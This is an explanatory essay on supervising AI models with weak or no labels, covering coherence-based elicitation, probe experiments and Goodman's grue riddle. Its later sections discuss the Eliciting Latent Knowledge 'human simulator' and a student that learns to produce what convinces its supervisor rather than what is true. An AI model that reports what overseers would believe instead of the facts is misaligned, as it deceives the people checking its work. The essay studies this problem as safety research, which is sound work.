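The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most probable answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues use the example of someone choosing sauces for a burger and for fries. With probability 0.3, the person has mayonnaise on both. Otherwise the person has mustard or some third sauce on the burger and ketchup or some third sauce on the fries, and each of these four combinations has probability 0.175. Mustard on the burger (0.35) is therefore more probable than mayonnaise on the burger (0.3), but mayonnaise on both is more probable than any other pair.

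Making answers more coherent is the same as shortening their description, because an ideal code based on the model's probabilities uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for a set of answers. It needs 1.74 bits for the two mayonnaises and 2.51 for mustard with ketchup. Some earlier examples also used a prior that favours short descriptions, but here the pretrained model supplies the code. Without labels, the training loss drops out of the Bayesian formula and only the penalty from the prior remains.

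Several label-free methods fit this description at least roughly. In a debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides, and each revises its argument in reply to the other. Qiu and colleagues show that this process amounts to sampling coherent pairs of arguments. Bootstrapping approximates the same process under certain conditions. ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

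Mutual predictability and coherence can score the same answers differently. Suppose two questions have only two possible sets of answers, yes to both with probability 0.99 or no to both with probability 0.01. In either set, each answer follows with certainty from the other, so both sets get a perfect score for mutual predictability. Their coherence differs by about 6.6 bits because coherence also counts how probable the first answer was. In practice, ICM starts from a few labels and adds more, so the model's initial expectations still influence which set ICM reaches.

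Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the true answers. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so its prior came from more than pretraining.

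### What the theorem proves

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues (Theorem 5.5) concerns a learner that does have some true labels. It has $N$ of them, for randomly chosen questions, and picks the set of answers with the best training accuracy minus a penalty for description length under a prior $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy exceeds a lower bound in which the prior appears only through the term

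$$-\sqrt{\frac{2}{N \log_2(1/\delta)}}\;\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P),$$

apart from smaller corrections. Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the true answers come from. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D} \| P)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to describe those answers with a code built for $P$ instead of $\mathcal{D}$. The bound is highest for the prior closest to $\mathcal{D}$ in this sense. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available, since it has learned from the largest sample of text. That is a reasonable assumption about language models, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

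The theorem also requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 500 bits, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ might have to be 5,000. The bound also subtracts $\sqrt{2\log_2(1/\delta)/N}$ from the accuracy, where $N$ is the number of true labels, so in this example it guarantees nothing unless there are more than 10,000 of them. Qiu and colleagues call the requirement a strong assumption. They also say that the result is about a worst-case bound and doesn't establish that coherence beats other penalties in practice.

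A simpler result in the same paper gives a better sense of what a good prior is worth. If the true answers take $B$ bits to describe under the prior, the learner's accuracy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4B + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 true labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this formula guarantees about 80% accuracy if the true answers take 100 bits to describe, but only about 37% if they take 1,000. A prior that gives the true answers a shorter description therefore raises the guaranteed accuracy for the same number of labels, but the formula guarantees nothing without labels.

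For the label-free case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, because a model's pretraining data already contain many examples of good answers, finding answers that cohere with the model should be roughly equivalent to fitting those examples with a penalty for length. Their argument relies on two approximations that they don't prove. But the conjecture explains why they say that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior", and so why they call the whole process semi-supervised even though the last stage uses no labels.

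### Does weak supervision work the same way?

On these datasets, a few thousand true labels added little to what the models could already do. This may be because people write a great deal about whether calculations are correct, which popular beliefs are false and what makes advice helpful, so a model trained on their writing has had many chances to learn these concepts. ICM can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting.

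Training without labels therefore still involves supervision. Online corrections of mistaken calculations and myths work much like labels, and the pretraining data contains millions of them. People also chose the consistency rules and worded the task. The two-world argument applies here too. If the true answer to every TruthfulQA question were reversed, ICM would produce the same labels from the same model, and its accuracy would be 9% instead of 91%.

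The models may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining. Wen and colleagues can't inspect Llama's training data, but they argue that contamination is less of a concern because the models did badly with no examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence, since their own results show that a prompt without examples can badly understate what a model knows. Their point that the Claude assistant's training data were not part of its pretraining is more convincing.

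Similar accuracy does not establish that weak-to-strong students also succeed by ignoring their supervisors and using what they already know. A student trained on weak labels has to resist the supervisor's systematic errors, which ICM never encounters. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the pattern of errors in the weak labels also made a large difference to the PGR. It should have made little difference if the labels served only to identify a task the student already knew how to do.

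A direct test would be to train one copy of a pretrained model on a weak supervisor's labels and another on the model's own labels, then compare their answers question by question. If both copies rely on the same knowledge, they should make mostly the same mistakes, and the weakly supervised copy's mistakes should hardly change when the supervisor's mistakes change.

The amount of data matters too. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their GSM8K and Alpaca experiments with about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000. Fine-tuning on true labels improved by around 10 percentage points, but the label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They suggest that small training runs mainly draw out abilities the model already has, whereas larger ones add new abilities. If fine-tuning on true labels gained 10 points in Wen and colleagues' GSM8K experiment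 and ICM's result didn't change, ICM would close about 72% of the gap instead of 96%.

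## What do the supervisor's labels contribute?

A model that can do a thousand tasks still needs some indication of which one its trainer wants. In the label-free experiments, the wording of the questions mostly indicated the task, because a model asked whether a solution is correct will usually judge correctness. When the wording doesn't specify the task, labels have to, and we can calculate how many labels are needed.

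### How many labels does it take to choose a task?

Suppose a student starts with 1,024 concepts, all equally likely. Since $1024 = 2^{10}$, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. A yes-or-no label that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, carries at most

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.278 \text{ bits},$$

so the student needs at least $10/0.278$, or 36, labels.

The number of labels the student needs depends on how much the concepts differ. Suppose each wrong concept disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, and the student picks the concept that matches the most labels. By Chernoff's bound, the probability that a particular wrong concept matches at least as many of $m$ labels as the right one is at most $0.9^m$. There are 1,023 wrong concepts, so the student's chance of picking one of them is at most $1023 \times 0.9^m$, which falls below 1% at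 110 labels. With 110 labels, the student is therefore almost certainly right on all inputs, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. Without labels, it could only pick a concept at random and would probably be right on half of the inputs.

A student without such a list has to learn the concept itself. If describing the concept takes 1,000 bits, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 3,600 labels. A pretrained student is usually in between, because its concepts are not equally likely. Choosing a concept with prior probability $2^{-k}$ takes about $k$ bits, so salient concepts need few labels and obscure ones need many.

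Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for small neural networks that learn a reward. The reward for the target task depends on one weighted sum of the input's $d$ numbers, and the weights define a direction in $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed this direction down to a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The number of weak labels the student needs then grows as $s^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on $d$. If $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, this is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants. A learner that did not know the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000.

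The theorem requires a fairly accurate supervisor and inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace. It doesn't guarantee that the student finds the direction more precisely than its supervisor did. It therefore supports the idea that choosing a task is easier than learning one, but it doesn't explain how a student outperforms its supervisor.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built a task in which the model could not infer what the raters wanted. They imagined raters who love poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the team kept the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only to judge which poem was better. Internal coherence maximization did no better than random guessing.

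The model could easily have found the word "sun" in a poem, but it lacked information about the raters, and making its own judgments coherent could not provide it. The method would have produced exactly the same labels if the raters had disliked the sun. Even a poor supervisor could have helped. If the model's prior on "the better poem mentions the sun" was one in a million, choosing that concept would take about 20 bits of information, or at least 72 labels of 80% accuracy.

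Wen and colleagues designed this task to be impossible without labels, so we can't tell from the result how often real tasks have the same problem.

### When another concept is more salient

A clear instruction doesn't always solve the problem either. Canavan and colleagues tested tasks in which the prompt stated what to judge, but a different concept may have been more salient to the model. They compared several prompting methods, including bootstrapping, with *probes*, which are linear functions of a model's activations. They found some probes without labels, using either contrast-consistent search or principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the direction in which the differences between the "yes" and "no" copies of a question vary most. They trained other probes on true labels from a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. They used the true answers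 to decide which end of each label-free probe's scale meant "true", which gave the probe one bit of information about the labels.

In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and had to pick the correct one. The team then added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

| Added feature | What the team changed | Effect on accuracy |
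|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentioned that a professor had given this solution's answer | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion caused the largest drop because it was the most salient of the three features. Some of the drop may also have come from a sensible inference. In most writing, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is good evidence, and nothing in the prompt showed that this professor was right only half the time, as labels would have.

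The next test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. For prompts about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the stance labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. The same happened for prompts about whether the statement was factually correct, except with ensembles of PCA probes.

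Comments from a news site gave a similar result. The prompt was a question about whether a comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapping, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

In principle, a handful of weak labels could correct this. Factual correctness and political stance give different answers on roughly half of the statements, so 20 labels would include about ten on which they differ. If the labels are 80% accurate and their errors don't follow political stance, about eight of these ten will favour factual correctness and two will favour stance. Each label shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the net six labels shift them towards factual correctness by $4^6$, or about 4,000. A student with a strong enough prior on political stance would need more labels. Canavan and colleagues did not test whether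 weak labels have this effect, because their experiments include no weak-to-strong methods.

### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Labels also show how common each answer is. Most datasets in this field are balanced, with about as many true statements as false ones, but someone looking for rare failures will have mostly normal examples. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. The label-free probes did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, as expected, but they did as well or better with only incorrect solutions.

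That second result is puzzling. Before training a probe, the team subtracts the average activation of the "yes" copies from each one, and does the same for the "no" copies. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" copy is false and every "no" copy is true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false copies.

In a more realistic test, the task was to detect sequences of ten computer commands that downloaded and ran malware. The team measured the chance that a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The share of safe sequences didn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on command sequences.

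*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that label-free methods already did badly on the balanced version of this task. It attributes this to salient features unrelated to safety, such as length.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the maths solutions very high or very low and the opinions in the middle. The team calculated what share of the variance in an equal mixture of the two kinds of score came from the maths scores. This share would be 50% if the two distributions were identical, and 80% if they had the same average but the maths scores had four times the variance.

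Every method without labels for this task stayed below 60%, including some that were good at ranking the maths solutions. Some label-free methods learned to separate maths from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. A probe trained on true labels, with a target of one half for every opinion, came much closer to the intended pattern. The model could therefore represent the difference between questions with and without an answer, but it needed labels to learn to use it.

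### Ensembles and easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues hoped that two additions would make these methods more reliable. The first was *ensembling*, or combining the scores of many probes. Truth might be among the few hundred most salient directions in a model's activations, even if it isn't the most salient. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components. In one version, each probe counted positively if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples and negatively otherwise. In another, probes that did well on the number comparisons got more weight.

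The second addition was to train a single probe on the easy labels and the unlabelled hard examples at the same time. The easy labels would rule out irrelevant concepts, and the hard examples would show which concepts were present in the task.

Both additions helped in some tests, but no technique did well across all of them. Ensembles of PCA components avoided the political-stance error on LIAR but made the corresponding error on the news comments.

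The calculation with 1,024 concepts suggests why easy labels have limited value. A label is evidence against a concept only if the concept gives a different answer on the labelled input. Comparisons between numbers have no political stance, so even a million correct labels on them would provide little evidence about whether the trainer wants the model to judge a politician's statement by its truth or its politics.

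### Training the student on its own labels

EleutherAI tested whether weak-to-strong students improve when they rely more heavily on their own predictions. For each of 21 datasets, the team trained a student on weak labels. The student then relabelled its own training questions, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new labels. They did this twice. Accuracy did not consistently improve, although there was reason to expect a benefit. The student was more accurate than its supervisor, so even a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student.

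The relabelled data added no information about the truth to what the student already had from pretraining and the weak labels. Another round of training could still have removed some of the errors the student had copied from those labels, but it seems that there were few to remove or that the new round reproduced them.

Other ways of giving the student's prior more influence did no better. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the pretrained student's activations and used them to discard the 10% of weak labels they disagreed with most, or to replace all the labels. Both methods did worse than plain training. Blending weak labels with the student's own confident answers beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $0.079$ on another).

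EleutherAI concludes that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This might not hold for larger models, since the same blend greatly raised PGR when OpenAI's team tested it with a much larger gap between student and supervisor.

Two rounds of relabelling are also too few to test EleutherAI's warning that a student might eventually drift to whatever concept is most salient, because the drift could be slow. Suppose there are two concepts, the true one with a prior of 0.2 and an unrelated one with a prior of 0.8. In each round, a fresh student sees labels from the previous student's concept and picks a concept at random according to its posterior. By Bayes' rule, a switch from the true concept to the unrelated one is four times as likely as a switch back. If the chances are 4% and 1% per round, a chain that starts with the true concept has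 an 8% chance of being at the unrelated one after two rounds and almost 80% after a hundred. In the long run, the probabilities approach those of the prior, whatever the original labels were.

If this happened on a task nobody can check, the student's answers might still look confident and consistent. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods could also fail without anyone noticing, because people would use them where they have no true answers. EleutherAI argues that someone must verify weak-to-strong generalization against a more reliable source than ordinary human labels.

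Such a check may not need many true labels. Li and Cai study how a trainer should weight several supervisors when training one student. Unlabelled data can't always determine the best weights. It can't distinguish between their two example worlds, but the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. With $m$ supervisors, though, the trainer has to estimate at most $m-1$ numbers from true labels, however many features the student uses. This result covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so it doesn't directly apply to fine-tuned language models.

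### Do labels also carry knowledge?

In the account so far, labels only determine which of its concepts the student uses. They might also supply correct answers that the student would otherwise get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate the two contributions. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pairing on 15 of the language tasks from the original OpenAI study, making 180 runs in all. These are the average accuracies.

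| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the row above it, which is the usual ceiling, because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the student trained on true labels gets wrong.

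Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a student trained on true labels was right. They then checked how a student trained on the supervisor's labels did on the questions that only one of the other two got right.

- When only the student trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, since the supervisor did not have the right answer.
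- When only the supervisor was right, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge that it gained from the supervisor.

The second percentage is substantial, but it applies to few questions. The averages in the table imply that out of 1,000 test questions, the student trained on true labels is right and the supervisor wrong on about 100, while the reverse is true on about 29. The weakly trained student therefore gets about 72 of the first group right and 12 of the second.

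Even those 12 may not all reflect knowledge from the supervisor. Two copies of the same student, both trained on true labels but with the examples in a different order, would disagree on some questions. On yes-or-no questions, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, and such changes are most likely where the model was nearly undecided. We can estimate how often these random changes occur from the questions that both the supervisor and the student trained on true labels get wrong, since neither model has the right answer there. If the weakly trained student were right on 15% of those questions, about 27 of the 42 percentage points would remain as evidence of knowledge from the supervisor. That 15% would be consistent with the averages if the weakly trained student were also right on 95% of the questions that both models get right.

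The 71.9% is hard to interpret too. The student trained on true labels learned from them, so its right answers don't prove that it knew those answers before training. The weakly trained student may also have corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes by averaging over similar training questions. "Elicitation" in this experiment therefore covers everything a student can do with its pretraining and a set of labels, except repeating the supervisor's answer.

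Goel and colleagues found some further evidence that differences between the two models matter. They measured how much more often the supervisor and the untrained student agreed than would be expected by chance given their accuracies. The lower this excess agreement was on a task, the more the student improved over its starting accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. After they controlled for the models' difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. They caution that this doesn't establish a cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

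The supervisor's knowledge can bring a student closer to the higher ceiling, but the student can outperform the supervisor only by correctly answering questions the supervisor gets wrong. Its answers to these questions must differ from the supervisor's, so they have to come from what it learned in pretraining or from labels for other questions that its prior treats as similar. The labels mostly select the task and occasionally add an answer the student lacked, while the student's prior makes it possible to do better than the supervisor.

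## Why do the labels not settle which concept is learned?

Labels can pick one concept out of a list if every other concept on the list implies a different answer to at least one labelled question. But they can't rule out a rival concept that implies the correct answer to every question the supervisor can label. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described such rivals in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called the puzzle they create the new riddle of induction.

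### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue" for objects that are either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before it. Let the date be 1 January 2030. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because it was examined before 2030, also grue. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first observed in 2031 would be green under the first generalization and blue under the second.

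Goodman accepted David Hume's argument that past regularities don't guarantee future ones, and asked why people base predictions on some regularities and not on others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect the next piece to conduct it too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect the next man to be one.

Grue looks like an artificial patchwork of two colours and a date because we take "green" and "blue" as basic words. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things observed before the date that are blue and to all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

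Richard Swinburne proposed a different test, based on whether we need to know the date to apply a word. We can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue, so by this test we should base our predictions on "green".

Goodman's own answer was that some words are *projectible*, or fit for predicting new cases, because they are *entrenched*, meaning that people have often used them in predictions that came true. People have used "green" this way for thousands of years and have never used "grue" this way. Few philosophers found this answer satisfying. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it fails to solve the problem, and Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that entrenchment might be a historical accident.

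The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some preference among the functions that fit its data. Goodman's riddle further suggests that a preference for simple functions, which seems the natural choice, depends on the language used to describe them.

### The supervisor's version of grue

Suppose a supervisor labels computer programs as working or broken. She can test short programs thoroughly and never mislabels one, but she can only read through long ones, and she misses some bugs. A student learns from her labels on 1,000 short programs. Those labels fit both "the program works" and "the program works if it is short, and would convince the supervisor if it is long". Program length plays the role of the date in Goodman's definition. Both concepts give every short program the same label, so even a million such labels would leave the odds between them as they were in the student's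 prior.

The supervisor's case is harder than Goodman's in two ways. First, grue sounds artificial in English, but the imitation hypothesis is "convinces the supervisor", which takes no more words to state than the truth does. It covers exactly the same programs as "works if short, convinces the supervisor if long", because the supervisor is always right about short programs. A ban on patchwork definitions therefore wouldn't exclude it. Second, Swinburne's test wouldn't exclude it, because we can find out whether a program convinces the supervisor without knowing how long it is.

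The other difference is that the emerald question can be settled in 2030, when anyone can look at a newly mined emerald and see its colour. If nobody can ever check the long programs, a student that has learned the wrong concept may go on using it without anyone noticing.

So far the labels have been perfect, and the truth and the imitation hypothesis have fit them equally well. If the supervisor also mislabels a few short programs, say because she overlooks bugs that involve leap years, the imitation hypothesis fits the labels better. To learn the truth, the student then needs a prior strong enough to outweigh the labels. Goodman's puzzle requires less of the prior, because the evidence there fits green and grue equally well.

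### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem in a system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show if the system carries out a given plan. People use the forecasts to approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But the forecast also looks safe when a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake.

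To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the fact that the diamond is fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can label the answers only in simple situations, where they can tell what happened. At least two reporters would fit those labels.

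- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

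When a plan fools the person watching, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe.

Better labels help, but a similar rival concept still fits them. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks three others notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets a training question wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

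Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that teach people new science. The rival concept then becomes "what a person with the best available assistants would conclude". Each improvement in the assistants is like moving the date in Goodman's definition of grue further into the future.

### A penalty and its counterexample

Since both reporters can fit every label, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would be higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator. One of their proposals uses the order in which the predictor performs its computations.

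Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 steps. By step 300 it has computed that a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. It does not finish the video, in which the screen later rips and reveals the theft, until step 1,000.

1. The direct translator can answer at step 300, when the predictor has established where the diamond is.
2. The human simulator has to wait until step 1,000, because a person's conclusion depends on whether the video shows the rip.
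3. The trainer charges each reporter for all the predictor's steps that it relies on. The translator pays for 300 and the simulator for 1,000.
4. The trainer also charges for the reporter's own computation. Otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself for free.

This penalty favours the translator, but a third reporter can do better than both. It answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is.

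A more skilful robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. By step 100, the predictor has computed that he rigs the camera, but not whether he steals anything. A person is already certain to believe the diamond is there, so the third reporter answers "yes" using only 100 steps. The translator needs more steps to determine whether the robber steals the diamond. If he does, the third reporter is wrong.

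Training could select this reporter if, in some training situations, a person's belief became predictable before the facts did and turned out to be correct. The reporter would then answer every training question correctly with less computation than the translator. The penalty was based on the assumption that opinions take longer to work out than facts, which is often but not always true.

The Center rejects a strategy if anyone can describe a single plausible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. The counterexample therefore shows that the penalty can fail, but not how often it would.

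### How many mistakes can the trainer afford?

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, although they acknowledge that any systematic error favours the human simulator. They cite Yudkowsky as someone who considers such errors the central obstacle for powerful systems. They consider inductive bias the more basic problem, because a student could learn the human simulator even from perfect labels. A bias strong enough to favour the translator when the labels are perfect would still favour it if a few labels were wrong.

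The tolerable rate of systematic errors could be very small. They estimate that if training the honest reporter takes 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be safe. If it takes a billion labels, the rate might have to be about one in a billion. The supervisors in the experiments by Goel and colleagues were wrong about a fifth of the time, so even if only a small share of their errors were systematic, the rate would exceed these limits.

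They suggest that a trainer penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. These measures should catch carelessness and doubtful cases, but they would do less about a mistake that people make confidently and keep making after hearing the critic's objections.

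### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Entrenchment, one proposed solution to Goodman's riddle, doesn't obviously favour the truth over the supervisor's opinion. Engineers have long succeeded in predicting which machines will work, but advertisers and pollsters have also succeeded in predicting what people will think. Moreover, people counted a prediction as successful when they checked it and believed that it had come true. Whenever they were right about this, a prediction of what people would believe would have succeeded too.

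W. V. Quine tried to explain why some predicates seem natural. On his account, people see green things as similar, and as forming a *natural kind*, because evolution shaped their sense of similarity. Noticing green things helped their ancestors survive in a way that noticing grue things would not have. This gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity, though Buckner points out that it doesn't show less natural predicates would predict badly.

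Some features that people can't perceive seem to predict an image's label well. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change, and a neural network will classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that suggest networks are responding to useful features in such cases, rather than to meaningless quirks of their training data, as many had thought. Networks trained only on altered images did well on ordinary new ones. When the team removed the imperceptible features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. Those features must therefore carry real information about what is in the picture, and a student can succeed with a sense of similarity quite unlike ours.

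Even a student that shared our sense of similarity might not prefer the truth. Evolution gave our ancestors feedback that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a poisonous berry kills whoever eats it. Weak labels only give a student feedback on whether it agrees with its supervisor. The supervisor's opinion can also correspond to a natural kind. For example, programs that convince a reader tend to resemble each other, with tidy layouts, sensible names and helpful comments.

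Buckner also discusses an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people meaningless images that networks confidently classify as familiar objects, and asked them to guess the networks' answers. For most of the images, people did well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture how things look to people but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. For a student with this limitation, "looks correct" would be a more natural concept than "is correct".

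### Measuring simplicity by program length

We could try to avoid depending on human judgement by defining a hypothesis's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a limit. If $K_P(x)$ and $K_Q(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ in two general-purpose languages, then

$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c,$$

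where $c$ is roughly the number of bits needed to write an interpreter for one language in the other. It doesn't depend on $x$.

Changing the language can shift the length of each hypothesis by up to $c$, so it can shift the difference between two lengths by up to $2c$. Suppose $c$ is 500 bits and the truth is 800 bits shorter than its rival in one language. In the other language, the rival could be 200 bits shorter than the truth. Only a lead of more than 1,000 bits would guarantee that the truth stays shorter. In an ordinary language, green's lead over grue is probably a few dozen bits, about enough to state a date and a second colour, so the limit does not rule out a language in which grue is shorter.

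Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that vocabulary matters less as problems become more complicated. He compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function $F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$. A programmer could recover multiplication by writing

$$xy = \frac{F(x,y) - F(x,0) + y}{2}$$

once, and then use that definition from then on. The extra length is the same for a small program as for a huge one. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where $n$ is the size of the learning problem.

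He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, not just in their basic words. Someone who didn't know differential equations might need enormous tables of results to use Newton's mechanics, and would find it no simpler than the ancient system of epicycles. He also says that complexity theory doesn't solve the riddle, since vocabulary could still affect a prediction about the colour of emeralds. He sees the question of why the world is easier to describe with green than with grue as a question about the world.

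### Is the truth shorter than the opinion?

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the true concept might not have the shorter program. It probably would in the example of the supervisor who tests short programs and only reads long ones. Imitating her requires testing, reading, and a rule for when to switch, while judging programs correctly requires only testing, provided that the student can test long programs too.

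In the vault example, people always watch the video and draw conclusions from it, correctly in easy cases and wrongly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity in this situation, but the penalty may not keep favoring the translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. The translator needs only a mapping from each human concept to something in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, the translator can get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator's length depends only on people.

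They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor represents individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. A reporter that translates from cells to objects has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while one that simulates people only has to store their rules of thumb about how objects behave.

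Suppose there are five kinds of object and the human simulator's rules of thumb take 10,000 bits. If each object has 100 cells, the translator needs 500 bits to store the patterns, one bit per cell for each kind of object, and is much simpler than the simulator. With 10,000 cells per object, the translator needs 50,000 bits. The rules of thumb may grow too, but more slowly, and if they still take about 10,000 bits, the complexity penalty now favours the human simulator. The translator loses its advantage here because the problem is large, whereas Aaronson holds that a poor choice of vocabulary stops mattering on large problems.

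Christiano and colleagues also tried penalizing the time a reporter takes. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. But the simulator could still be faster if the predictor has ten trillion variables, because looking up the relevant ones could take a long time and the human reasoning needed for the training questions might be quick. Adding very hard questions doesn't automatically help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as decoding an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. Someone might still design a set of training questions for which honest translation is faster.

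### Adding measurement to simplicity

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that an extreme version of Goodman's trick defeats any measure of simplicity based on wording alone. We can combine all of a theory's equations into one quantity, $\Xi$, such as the sum of their squared errors, which is zero exactly when they all hold. We can then write the whole theory as $\Xi = 0$, and no theory could be shorter.

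Scorzato's solution is to judge a theory's assumptions together with a list of the quantities it treats as directly measurable. A measurement of such a quantity must give a central value and an error bar without gaps. Rewriting a theory as $\Xi = 0$ doesn't generally preserve this property. A theory's complexity is then the complexity of the simplest formulation that predicts the same measurements with the same precision.

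Grue is hard to measure near midnight, when the color that counts as grue changes. A stone that looks green is grue just before midnight and bleen just after, so an observer with a slightly inaccurate clock can't tell which it is near midnight, and there is no intermediate value between the two.

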